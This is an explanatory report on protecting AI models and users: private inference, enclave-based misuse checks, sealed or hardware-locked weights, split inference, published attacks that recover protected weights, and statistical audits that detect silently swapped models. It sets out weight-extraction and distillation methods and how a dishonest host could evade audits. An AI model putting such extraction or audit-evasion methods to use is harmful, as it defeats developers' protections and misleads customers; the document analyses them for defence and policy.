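The function f is hard to compute on encrypted numbers because it isn't a weighted sum. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which is enough to approximate f, but every operation adds noise to the result. Too much noise would make decryption fail, so after enough operations the server has to refresh the numbers in a compute-intensive step called bootstrapping. A language model applies such functions in every layer for every token. The encrypted numbers are also large polynomials, and *Trustworthy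 AI Inference Systems* (Cammarota, Schunter and colleagues, 2020) notes that mainstream chips are not designed for them.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that existing frameworks can practically handle only models with "tens of millions of parameters". They were considering a different use, in which a developer releases encrypted weights and controls who can send inputs to the model, but they draw the limit from research on private inference, so it applies to users' privacy too. If the limit is 50 million parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model is 1,400 times the limit and a two-trillion-parameter model is 40,000 times the limit.

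Secure multi-party computation splits the secret among several servers instead. Suppose the secret number is 7. The user picks 60 at random, sends it to one server, and sends 48 to another. The two shares add up to 108, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101, but neither share reveals anything alone. To multiply the secret by a weight of 5, each server multiplies its own share by 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, which gives 98 and 38. These add up to 136, which leaves a remainder of 35, the product of 5 and 7. To compute f, the servers have to exchange messages, and the traffic grows with the size of the model. The user also has to trust that the servers won't pool their shares.

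In a 2020 comparison, Cammarota and colleagues rated enclaves several orders of magnitude faster than both cryptographic methods. At the time, researchers had mostly tested the cryptographic methods on small image classifiers. These methods have improved since then, but Casper and colleagues' limit suggests that they remain impractical for large language models. For now, a user who won't trust any chip maker has to run the model locally.

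### Losing sight of misuse

A provider that can't read users' prompts loses much of its ability to watch for misuse. This conflict between privacy and monitoring became more pressing in May 2026, when Meta announced Incognito Chat, which extends Private Processing from summaries and writing help to whole conversations with its chatbot.

Christakis and Swire point out that when a provider can't see users' conversations, human reviewers can't read suspicious ones and the company can't refer threats in them to the police. It also can't train on the conversations or study them to find new ways in which people get around its safeguards. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to rely instead on other training data and on users who choose to report a conversation.

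The anonymity that protects users from targeting also hides patterns across requests. A host trying to stop distillation would normally look for one customer sending thousands of unusual prompts, but it can't do that if it can't link the prompts. It can still limit volume, because a separate server issues the anonymous credentials and knows which accounts receive them. But a limit low enough to slow a rival with many accounts would also stop a hospital from processing its records in bulk.

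Private inference may also reduce a provider's legal liability. Lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the provider knew, and Christakis and Swire point out that a company with no record of a conversation can be held responsible for less. They argue that regulators would have to examine how the company designed its safeguards, since nobody could review individual conversations. They expect police to object, as police have to encrypted messaging. Investigators would still have other sources, such as location records and data on seized devices, but unlike a messaging company, an AI provider runs one side of the conversation.

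### Checks inside the enclave

One proposed answer is to run the checks where the text is already readable. The model can refuse a dangerous request, and a separate classifier can examine both the request and the answer. The user receives an encrypted refusal that the provider never learns about. Christakis and Swire name particular Meta classifiers, but they cite a page about the Llama 3 models, so it isn't clear that Private Processing uses those classifiers. There is better evidence that it runs some checks of this kind. NCC Group's review covered "Output Guard" models, and Meta's white paper says that Private Processing hides even the amount of traffic to any classifiers, since that could reveal their results.

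Like checks in an ordinary service, these can miss ambiguous requests, new tricks and harmful projects that a user spreads over many innocent-looking messages. The provider also can't learn from the misses, so it has to use its own testers to look for weaknesses. Lasting bans are difficult too, because an enclave that keeps no data has no record of repeat offenders. It would have to send the identity of the user to block to some outside system, which would reveal something about the conversation.

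Sending only flagged conversations to human reviewers would still mostly expose innocent users if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 10 of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive 9 dangerous requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99.9% of the people whose privacy they breached would have done nothing wrong. Having the enclave refuse flagged requests instead would harm innocent users much less. To show whether misuse is rising, the enclave could give the provider only totals with random noise added. Google already uses protected software of this kind for general usage statistics.

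A user of such a service has to trust the chip makers and the people who inspect the software, and has to trust the relay company not to pool its records with the provider's. The checks also raise the questions of what they look for and where the result goes. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private, partly for good reason, since an attacker could practise against a published classifier. Its log has entries for the thresholds of its integrity checks, so outsiders may be able to see that a threshold has changed without knowing its value. A user can do without knowing exactly what the classifier looks for, provided that researchers can confirm from the published programs that its verdict can't be sent outside the enclave. If the provider later changed the program to send the verdict out, for example after a government order, the new program would have to appear in the log before phones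 would accept it.

If a government restricts a model because of its dangerous abilities, automated checks may not be enough, and the provider may have to control who gets access instead. A hospital can sign a contract under its own name and keep its own record of requests, which investigators could examine after an incident. The provider would see none of the text. Individuals lose more, because someone who wants to ask about an illness without giving a name would have to use an older open model at home or a weaker one through a private consumer service.

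## Running a protected model on the customer's own machines

Private inference still requires a network connection and a provider willing to keep serving the customer, and some customers can't rely on both. A ship or a remote clinic may lose its connection when it needs an answer. Networks that carry state secrets are often "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the internet. Banks and law firms may have to keep client data in their own buildings or country. Some governments worry that a foreign provider could cut them off, even if it promises to keep their data private.

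Organisations bound by such rules had historically relied on open-source models, according to thenote.app's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, a summary of a Google announcement. A developer that wants to serve them with a closed model has to put it on the machines the developer controls least. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes the problem as placing a multi-million-dollar asset on hardware that the provider doesn't manage, where someone may copy it.

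The three main ways to protect a model running on a customer's machines are to ship encrypted weights that only approved hardware can decrypt, tie the model to particular chips, or keep part of the model on the developer's servers.

| | Sealed weights | Hardware locking | Split inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | A key service that the developer controls or trusts | The approved chip, which regenerates the key | No key; the provider holds the missing layers |
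| What happens offline | The model runs until a restart or the end of a lease | The model keeps running | The model stops at once |
| How the developer revokes access | It refuses the next key request | It can't | It stops answering |
| What an attacker with the machine gains | An encrypted file, or all the weights if the hardware fails | The key, and so the weights | The customer's layers, and evidence about the others |

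### Weights that open only on approved hardware

A sealed deployment uses an enclave and attestation, as private inference does, but mainly to protect the developer from the customer. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard for it called Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the exchange, which in simplified form goes like this:

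1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer.
2. The customer's machine starts the approved program in an enclave. The program sends a key service a fresh attestation report from the processor and, if the developer requires it, from the GPU.
3. The key service checks the report and whether anyone has revoked the hardware's credentials.
4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can read it, and sends it.

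OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The 91 checks in the public test suite use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's signature, so passing them shows that the program logic works, but a developer still has to test the actual hardware.

The arrangement can work offline because the machine needs the key service only when it starts. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event at startup. A machine could run for months without a connection, but the developer couldn't cut off that customer until the next restart.

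A lease can limit the delay before revocation takes effect. The program erases the key after a fixed period unless the key service renews it. With a 30-day lease, an honest site can keep using the model for up to 30 days without a connection, but so can a customer whose access the developer has revoked. A ship that spends six weeks at sea needs a lease of at least 42 days, so the developer has to accept that revocation could take 42 days. The program also needs a clock that the machine's owner can't turn back. A permanently isolated site could keep its own key service in a tamper-resistant box, and the developer would have to send someone to renew or remove it.

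An attacker who steals the disk gets only the encrypted file, but one who extracts the processor's signing key could use it to sign a false report for an ordinary computer. The key service would then send the decryption key to that unprotected computer, because, as Help Net Security notes, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or someone has pulled it out of the hardware. Researchers have already broken enclaves by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory, and a customer who owns the machine can work on it for years in private.

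A successful attack also does more damage here than in private inference. An attacker who compromises a private inference server can read the requests it handles until the provider finds out, whereas one who opens a sealed copy keeps the weights permanently. If a developer ships a model to 100 sites, each with an independent 1% chance of a successful extraction, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A developer can lower this risk by issuing keys only to processors it has registered, and by having its own staff or a trusted contractor maintain the machines.

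The customer can also copy much of the model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation), without breaking the protection on the weights. A server that produces 2,000 tokens a second would generate a million answers of 1,000 tokens in just under six days, and on an isolated site the developer would see none of them. The sealed program could count tokens and stop at a limit, but a hospital using the model to process its archive might reach the same limit.

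Speed is a smaller problem, at least on one server. NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of normal performance with the protection on, which is a vendor's best case. The protection covers groups of up to eight GPUs and encrypts the links between GPUs in a group. The recommended setup for Kimi K3 has at least 64 chips, so a model of that size would span at least eight groups, and the developer would have to protect the network that joins them.

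### Closed models on customers' premises

Google announced the first large offer of this kind in April 2025. Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud in customers' own buildings, with a public preview from the third quarter of the year (Shirodkar, 2025). The system comes in connected and air-gapped versions and ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks. The air-gapped version was already authorised for US government work classified Secret and Top Secret, according to thenote.app. NVIDIA, which supplies the GPUs, named public-sector, healthcare and financial customers whose rules had kept them from using Gemini in the cloud.

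The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reports that confidential computing on the Blackwell chips keeps others from viewing or changing the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, and also lets the model's owner guard the model against unauthorised access or tampering. Protecting fine-tuning data matters because an air-gapped customer can't send training examples to a hosted service.

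Anthropic followed on 2 December 2026, when Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) explains that the customer provides space and electricity, and Amazon installs and runs the chips, networks and storage. The customer can share the capacity with trusted partners, such as agencies in a national AI programme. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are available, and Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) adds that Claude Fable is available in a limited number of regions. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming to the same service.

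Amazon says its new security hardware, Nitro v7, gives "zero operator access", so that neither its own staff nor the model's developer can see prompts, answers or uploaded files. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was also one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. According to Clubic, Amazon also says the service meets Anthropic's security requirements. These are the companies' own statements, made at the launch. There is not yet a public record of what attackers and auditors found, as there is for Apple's and Meta's private inference systems.

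There seems to be demand for the service, but it is hard to tell how many customers already use it. Wheatley describes the Turkish bank Akbank as already using it for customer support and risk management, while Infobae lists Akbank among organisations that want to use it. Akbank has to keep its systems and data in Turkey. Forlex, a Brazilian legal software company, says many law firms need client data to stay in their own data centres. The oil company Petrobras is still studying whether the service is feasible and worth the money.

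This arrangement suits a bank better than it suits a government that wants independence. It meets the bank's need for the computing to happen in the right place. The government would have an American company's machines on its soil, with that company running them. An order from Washington could oblige Amazon to stop supporting them, much as the June directive obliged Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. The developer is willing to ship the model only because it can revoke access, and such a government wants to avoid being subject to that power. A small clinic may not have the money or the room for a managed AI data centre.

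### Locking a model to a kind of chip

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) look for a way to use a closed model offline without a key service. They suggest, for example, a diagnostic model that runs only on a particular hospital scanner. They distinguish hard locks, which make the model useless on other hardware, from soft locks, which only make it slower or less accurate there.

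A soft lock exploits the fact that chips differ in the kinds of arithmetic they do quickly. The developer fine-tunes the model with the loss

L = L₁ + λ(ε − L₂)²,

where L₁ is the model's error in the approved format, L₂ is its error in another format, and ε is a high error that the developer chooses. The first term keeps the model accurate on approved chips, and the second pushes its error elsewhere up to ε. Clifford and colleagues locked an image classifier in this way so that it failed if someone deleted a quarter of its weights to make it run more cheaply. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 10%, which is what guessing among ten kinds of image would achieve.

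The lock is weaker against attackers willing to use more computing. An attacker whose chip lacks the approved arithmetic can emulate it in software, which roughly doubled the running time of a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. Attackers with training data can also retrain the model. When the lock guarded against deleting half the weights, about five passes through the data restored most of the accuracy. One attempt to make a model work in one eight-bit format but not another failed, and left the approved version with about 47% accuracy.

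A hard lock takes its key from the chip. Clifford and colleagues' simplest version counts the clock cycles a GPU needs to add numbers repeatedly. The count becomes a five-symbol fingerprint, which the developer uses to encrypt the weights. An approved machine repeats the measurement, gets the same fingerprint and decrypts the model as it loads.

Five symbols of this kind allow at most 2²⁰, or about a million, fingerprints, so the team made each guess slow to test. Decrypting with the wrong key normally gives evenly spread numbers, which are easy to tell from real weights because real weights cluster around zero. The team reshaped the weights before encrypting them so that every key yields plausible ones, and an attacker has to run the model to test each guess. For a small image model, trying every fingerprint would take 1.3 × 2²⁰ seconds, or about 16 days, on one processor. A larger model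 would take longer.

An attacker wouldn't need to guess, however, because an RTX 3090 and an RTX A6000 have the same fingerprint, so anyone who buys either card has the key to a model locked to that kind of chip. A stronger version uses the pattern that appears in a GPU's memory when it is switched on, which comes from tiny differences in manufacturing. The pattern can identify a single chip and supply more than 256 bits, which is too many to guess. But it varies a little each time, so the lock needs error correction to get a stable key.

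Hardware locking gives the customer the most freedom of the three designs, because the model works offline for as long as the chip does and nobody can revoke access. The lock can stop someone who steals only the file. But the key is on a machine that the customer controls, so the customer can run the fingerprinting program, write down the result and decrypt the file anywhere. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to authorised hardware from the threats they consider, and state that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

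Locking a model to approved machines can also shut out honest users. One of the fingerprints used to identify a machine comes from tiny rounding errors and changes with the version of the machine-learning software, so a routine update could disable the model on an approved machine. Clifford and colleagues suggest tolerating some variation from new drivers and ageing chips.

### Splitting the model between two machines

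In split inference, the customer runs some of the model's layers and the provider runs the rest. The customer's machine might run the first and last layers of an 80-layer model. For each token, it sends the activations from its first layers to the provider, which runs the middle layers and returns new activations. The customer's last layers turn these into a token.

Because each token depends on the one before, each round trip must finish before the next can start. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the customer gets at most 1/0.05 = 20 tokens a second, however fast the chips are, and a 500-token answer takes at least 25 seconds. With 10 milliseconds of computing per token, the rate is 1/0.06 ≈ 17 tokens a second, and cutting the computing to 1 millisecond raises it only to about 19.6. Over a satellite link with a round trip of 600 milliseconds, the limit is 1.7 tokens a second, so split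 inference is slowest for users with the poorest connections. An ordinary API avoids the problem because the provider generates the whole answer on its own machines and streams the tokens to the customer.

Speed also depends on where the model is split. If the provider keeps two separate blocks of layers, each token needs two trips and the limit falls to 10 tokens a second. If the provider keeps a small part of each of the 80 layers, each token needs 80 trips, which take four seconds.

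There are several ways to make fewer or shorter trips:

- **Move the server closer.** A round trip of 10 milliseconds raises the limit to 100 tokens a second.
- **Send the prompt all at once.** The model can process all the words of a prompt in parallel, so reading it takes one trip. It does take bandwidth. With 8,192 two-byte activations per token, a 1,000-token prompt comes to about 16 megabytes, which takes 1.3 seconds at 100 megabits a second.
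- **Guess ahead.** A small open model on the customer's machine drafts several tokens, and the split model checks them all in one trip. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and supplies the correct token in its place.

If the small model drafts k tokens and each has an independent chance p of being right, one trip yields on average

1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ

tokens. With k = 4 and p = 0.8 that is about 3.4, which raises the limit from 20 tokens a second to about 67. Longer drafts help less and less, because at p = 0.8 the average can never exceed 5. The gain is smallest on hard or unusual text, where the small model often guesses wrongly, and drafting takes some time too.

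Splitting a model does little by itself to protect the customer's privacy. The provider built the layers that the customer runs, so it can test every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the prompt, see which one produces the activations it received, and repeat the process for each later token. For a 500-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 50 million trial runs of a few layers. The customer could add noise to the activations, which would reduce quality somewhat, or ask the provider to run its part in an enclave.

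### Recovering the layers that the provider keeps

Keeping some layers back protects the provider only if the customer can't work out what they are. *OML* (Cheng, 2025) calls the part the owner keeps the "critical compute" and says it should be as small as possible, so that users can run most of the computation themselves. But it also finds that perfect protection is impossible if the attacker controls the released part and can make unlimited authorised queries, because the answers contain enough information to reproduce the model's behaviour. The owner therefore has to limit the number of queries.

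In split inference, the customer sees both what goes into the layers the provider keeps and what comes out, so every query reveals something about them. If the provider kept only a single matrix with 8,192 columns, 8,192 independent inputs would be enough to solve for it exactly. A full layer would take more. In a one-terabyte model with 80 equal layers, each layer is 12.5 gigabytes, so at 16 kilobytes of activations per token an exact copy would need at least about 760,000 tokens. At 20 tokens a second, that is less than 11 hours, and long prompts would supply the tokens faster. A thief who only wants a layer that works about as well can train a replacement on the same inputs and outputs, possibly with far fewer tokens. Keeping more layers makes copying harder, but a provider that keeps nearly all of them is running an ordinary hosted service with an extra delay.

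Other designs avoid the network by splitting the model inside the customer's machine. A small enclave keeps the secrets and does the lighter calculations, while an ordinary GPU does the large matrix multiplications on disguised weights. To multiply an input X by a weight matrix W, the enclave gives the GPU a disguised matrix W̃, the GPU returns XW̃, and the enclave removes the disguise to get XW. Adding a matrix R of random numbers to W would hide it well, but the enclave would have to calculate XR to remove the disguise, which is as much work as calculating XW itself. Designers therefore use disguises that take less work to remove, such as changing the order of the columns, multiplying each column by a secret number, or adding a matrix that is mostly zeros or has low rank.

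Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that several published schemes combine these same few tricks and share a weakness. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which is longer but points in the same direction. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, its columns still point in nearly the same directions as the public columns, so an attacker can match them. The team lined up several disguised versions of the weights, removed the added matrices as far as possible, and fine-tuned the result on answers from the protected model, using less than 1% as much data as that model's original training set. This produced close copies of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their own stronger disguise held up against the same attack, but they tested no attack designed for it and don't claim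 it is secure in general.

The designers of ArrowCloak, one of the schemes, cited a well-known hard problem in cryptography to support its security. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) nevertheless recovered between 99.92% and 100% of ArrowCloak's secret column order in six tests, without querying the protected model.

These attacks start from a public model, so they don't show that the same disguises would fail for a frontier model whose developer never published a related model. No one has shown that the disguises would work in that case either. They matter mostly for phones, laptops and older machines, because GPUs with their own enclaves make them unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues leave those GPUs out of their analysis.

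### Releasing altered weights

A developer could try to publish weights that run normally on ordinary hardware but resist copying and fine-tuning. The simplest attempt is to add a check that stops the model from running without the owner's permission. Cheng points out that a user who has the file can find the check and delete it. The protection therefore has to be part of the calculation itself.

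Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, set out what such a scheme would have to achieve. They describe it as five procedures, which train the model, run the original, create any keys, turn the original weights W into the released weights W′, and run W′. The scheme is correct if W and W′ give practically the same outputs. Its security depends on how often an attacker who has W′ can win one of three games:

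- **Weight recovery.** The attacker wins by producing weights practically the same as W.
- **Efficient inference.** The attacker wins by getting the right output with less computing than the released version needs.
- **Indistinguishability.** The attacker receives two different sets of weights trained on the same data and a released version of one of them, and has to say which it came from. Guessing wins half the time, so the measure is 2 |P(win) − ½|.

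A scheme is secure in one of these senses if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance. Yang and colleagues consider preventing weight recovery the weakest goal, because an attacker can profit from a model without recovering it exactly. They use the definition mainly to show that a scheme is broken.

They then broke TaylorMLP, a prominent scheme from 2024. It hides the weights in part of each layer, where the model calculates W·Act(z + b), with Act a fixed curve and b a list of constants. TaylorMLP publishes the coefficients of a series that approximates the result. With x short for z₀ + b, where z₀ is a chosen midpoint, the n-th coefficient is

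Θₙ = W · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(x) / n!,

where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of the curve. Users can calculate nearly the same outputs, up to eight times more slowly, and the designers claimed that nobody could feasibly fine-tune the released version.

The flaw is that every coefficient contains the same W, so dividing one by another cancels it. For example, if the curve is Act(x) = x³, the secret W is 0.5 and x is 2, the developer publishes Θ₁ = 3Wx² = 6 and Θ₂ = 3Wx = 3. The attacker divides Θ₁ by Θ₂ to get x = 2, then divides Θ₂ by 3x to get W = 0.5. Real curves need a numerical search instead of simple division, but the principle is the same.

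Yang and colleagues tried this on six models with up to 13 billion parameters. They recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the weights that TaylorMLP had disguised, each to within 1% of its true value. The largest model took under ten minutes on a computer without a GPU, at an estimated cost of $0.22.

They conclude that TaylorMLP also fails the other two tests, since an attacker with the original weights can run the fast version and can tell which model a release came from. The proof about efficient inference assumes that recovering the weights and running them once takes less computation than one run of the slow version. That isn't true of a ten-minute attack on a single short request, but the attack saves time over repeated use. If the slow version takes 8 seconds and the original takes 1, an attacker saves 7 seconds per request and would make up the 571 seconds that Yang and colleagues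 spent on their largest model after 82 requests.

Yang and colleagues want designers to state their security goals exactly, prove them from accepted assumptions, and invite attacks before release. Inviting attacks matters most because a developer can't recall published weights to fix a broken scheme. Yang and colleagues' three security games don't cover resistance to fine-tuning, which is a large part of the protection such schemes are meant to provide. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make undoing them more expensive.

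If the owner can't prevent copying, they may still be able to trace it. Cheng describes hiding secret questions with unusual answers in a model, so that the owner can later ask a suspicious service those questions to check whether it runs a copy. Researchers put 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without measurable harm to its performance. This helps against a company that sells access to a stolen copy, but not against someone who runs the copy in private, because the owner can't question it.

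## Protecting users against price rises, withdrawal and silent changes

A bank that runs Claude in its own data centre still depends on the developer's terms. The developer can raise the price, retire the model or serve something different under the same name. Downloading an open-weight model protects a user against all three. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) argues that competition among hosts pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of computing. Nobody else can take back or change the downloaded file, so a researcher can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

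Engineers can restore part of each protection for a closed model, but contracts or laws have to supply the rest.

| Risk | What engineers can build | What contract or law has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises | Sealed weights that several hosts can run | A limit on the developer's fee, or competition from open models |
| Silent changes | Fixed versions, and tests that detect a change | A duty to serve the promised version, with a penalty for breaking it |
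| Withdrawal | Old versions loaded on request, and copies in escrow | A right to continued service or to the escrowed copy |

### Rival hosts and the developer's fee

Sealed weights, which decrypt only on approved hardware, let a developer license one closed model to several hosts without giving any of them a readable copy. The hosts run the same encrypted file and compete on price, speed and location.

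Competition between hosts can push the price down towards the cost of computing plus the royalty they pay the developer, but no lower. For most open models the royalty is zero. Suppose computing costs $1 per million tokens, the royalty is $4 and the only host adds a margin of $1, for a price of $6. Rival hosts might bring the price down to nearly $5, but the developer could then raise the royalty to $6, which would push the price to about $7. To prevent this, the licence would have to fix the royalty for several years. It would also have to admit any host that meets published security standards, or the developer could drop a host that undercuts its own service.

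Open models can be much cheaper than closed ones. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, puts the open-weight GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at roughly one-fifth of the price. Part of the price difference may come from GLM needing less computing, rather than from the developer's fee. Models that score within a point of each other on a benchmark can also differ more in a customer's own work.

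Competition law could limit how a developer treats different customers. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy blueprint from Vanderbilt University, recommends banning unreasonable discrimination in price, speed or quality between similar users, including the developer's own products. According to Xu's *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Anthropic reduces its best model's abilities when a customer uses it to improve another company's model. The rule might cover this practice, but it would not stop a developer from raising the price for everyone.

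### Scheduled open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposal, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would put outside pressure on prices. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The proposal would require any laboratory that claimed this protection to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are now voluntary one-offs, so firms can't plan around them.

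Such releases would limit the price of closed models too. A customer will pay at most

p_open + (V_closed − V_open)

for a closed model, where p_open is the price of the open alternative and each V is what the customer gains from using that model. If the open model costs $1 per million tokens and the closed one is worth $4 more to the customer, the closed developer can charge up to $5. A new open release that halves the advantage to $2 cuts the limit to $3. If open releases stopped and the advantage grew to $8, the limit would rise to $9.

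According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that developers can't recall an open model or update its safeguards. Gupta and his colleagues answer that models would be evaluated before release, but evaluators can miss dangers that users later find. The evaluation also limits what the plan can do about prices. A model that a government restricts for its dangerous abilities would presumably fail the evaluation, so its users would benefit only from competition with weaker open models.

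Laboratories may also forgo the antitrust protection to avoid having to release models. They do seem to value the protection. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes antitrust law as too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms about security. However, the laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation. Gupta and his colleagues concede that a release has to beat Chinese models, be safe to publish and not harm the developer's intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions.

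The antitrust protection could also weaken competition. Distillation is one way to make cheap rival models, so allowing a few large firms to cooperate against it could lead them to work together to keep prices high. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have a related worry that safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies, Axios reports. Legislators could reduce the risk of collusion by limiting the antitrust protection to named kinds of security information and excluding information about prices and customers.

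*Position* (2025) proposes a narrower plan that would require laboratories to release only small "analog" models, after a set delay. These models would help safety researchers but would probably be too weak to hold down the price of frontier models.

### Fixing a version

A provider can keep a model version fixed by giving it a permanent name and promising not to change the model behind that name. The promise has to cover more than the weights, because a host can also change the answers by storing the weights with fewer bits to save money, changing how randomly the model picks words, or adding hidden instructions to every request.

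Safeguards can also change test results. Anthropic's Fable 5 doesn't answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, and the company's chatbot sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). A researcher who tested Fable on biology through the chatbot would partly be measuring Opus. If Anthropic changed which questions it redirects, the results would shift even though neither model had changed. A provider can help by labelling each answer with the model that produced it and publishing a dated record of every change to the service.

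Keeping a version fixed also conflicts with the safety advantage that Amodei claims for closed models, because a provider can't update safeguards inside a model it has promised not to change. The provider can instead leave the model unchanged and update a separate filter, so users can still repeat any answer the filter doesn't block.

### Testing whether the model has changed

Users can check a promise about versions with statistics. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. To look for a change over time, a user would do the following:

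1. Choose 25 prompts and request 10 answers to each, which gives 250 answers of up to 50 tokens. Store them.
2. Send the same requests again later, with the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they match. "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1972" match at four of five words.
4. Calculate D = w₁ + w₂ − 2b, where w₁ and w₂ are the average matches within the old and new samples, and b is the average between them.
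5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time. Report a change if the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

If the model hasn't changed, answers match about as often between the samples as within them, so D is close to zero. If answers match at 12 positions within each sample but only 9 between them, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

In simulations with 250 answers per sample and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting that a host had stored the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, and better at detecting that a host had swapped in a different model. Among 13 models, including five closed ones from OpenAI, it detected every such swap except those between Llama models, where it detected about three-quarters.

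A user who runs a separate test every month at the 5% level has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second, fresh test to confirm each alarm cuts the monthly false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, but it also cuts the detection rate from 77.4% to about 60% (0.774²).

Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version, with a 1% false-alarm rate, to 31 services from nine companies that hosted Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed, but didn't share the research with it before publication.) So even people who rent an open model can get a silently altered one. Unlike customers of a closed model, they can move to another host or run the weights themselves.

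A dishonest host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor feeds each answer through the claimed model and calculates

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ measures how surprising the model finds the word fragment at position t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise if the model had written the answer itself. A host that merely uses a different level of randomness shifts all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for a common shift. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit set by running the real model under many legitimate settings.

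With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a host replaced 10% of answers with another model's, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. It never caught the substitution in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect 10% substitution. All these results come from the company that developed the test, which ran each audit on a model whose weights it had.

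For a closed model, the developer could therefore use the test to check its licensed hosts, but outsiders couldn't use it to check the developer. Outsiders would have to take their reference from the service itself, as in Gao and colleagues' test for change. *KBF* (2026) also does this, recording a model's fingerprint through one chosen host and comparing other services with it. Such tests can show that two services differ, or that one has changed, but not that the reference answers came from the model the developer advertised.

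A provider might also recognise a test and send it to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires any test to resist cheating providers. Users can make tests harder to recognise by keeping their prompts secret and making them look like ordinary requests.

Cryptography could in principle let customers check whether a provider has changed a model's weights. The provider would publish a fingerprint of the weights and attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. But Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. Attestation is the practical alternative for now. If the enclave's signed report includes the fingerprint of the weights, a customer can check each month that the fingerprint has not changed. The customer still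 has to trust the hardware, and the provider has to agree to offer such reports.

### Old versions and escrow

Keeping an old model available costs money mainly because it takes up memory on expensive chips. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. At $2 an hour per GPU, that comes to about $228,000 a year even if nobody uses the model. Loading it one day a week to answer all the waiting requests together would cut the cost to about $32,000. A researcher repeating a study can wait a week, but a hospital with an approved system needs immediate answers and would have to pay for more GPU time. Engineers can make it cheaper for a provider to promise continued access, but the customer has a claim if the provider breaks that promise only if a contract sets a minimum period and a penalty.

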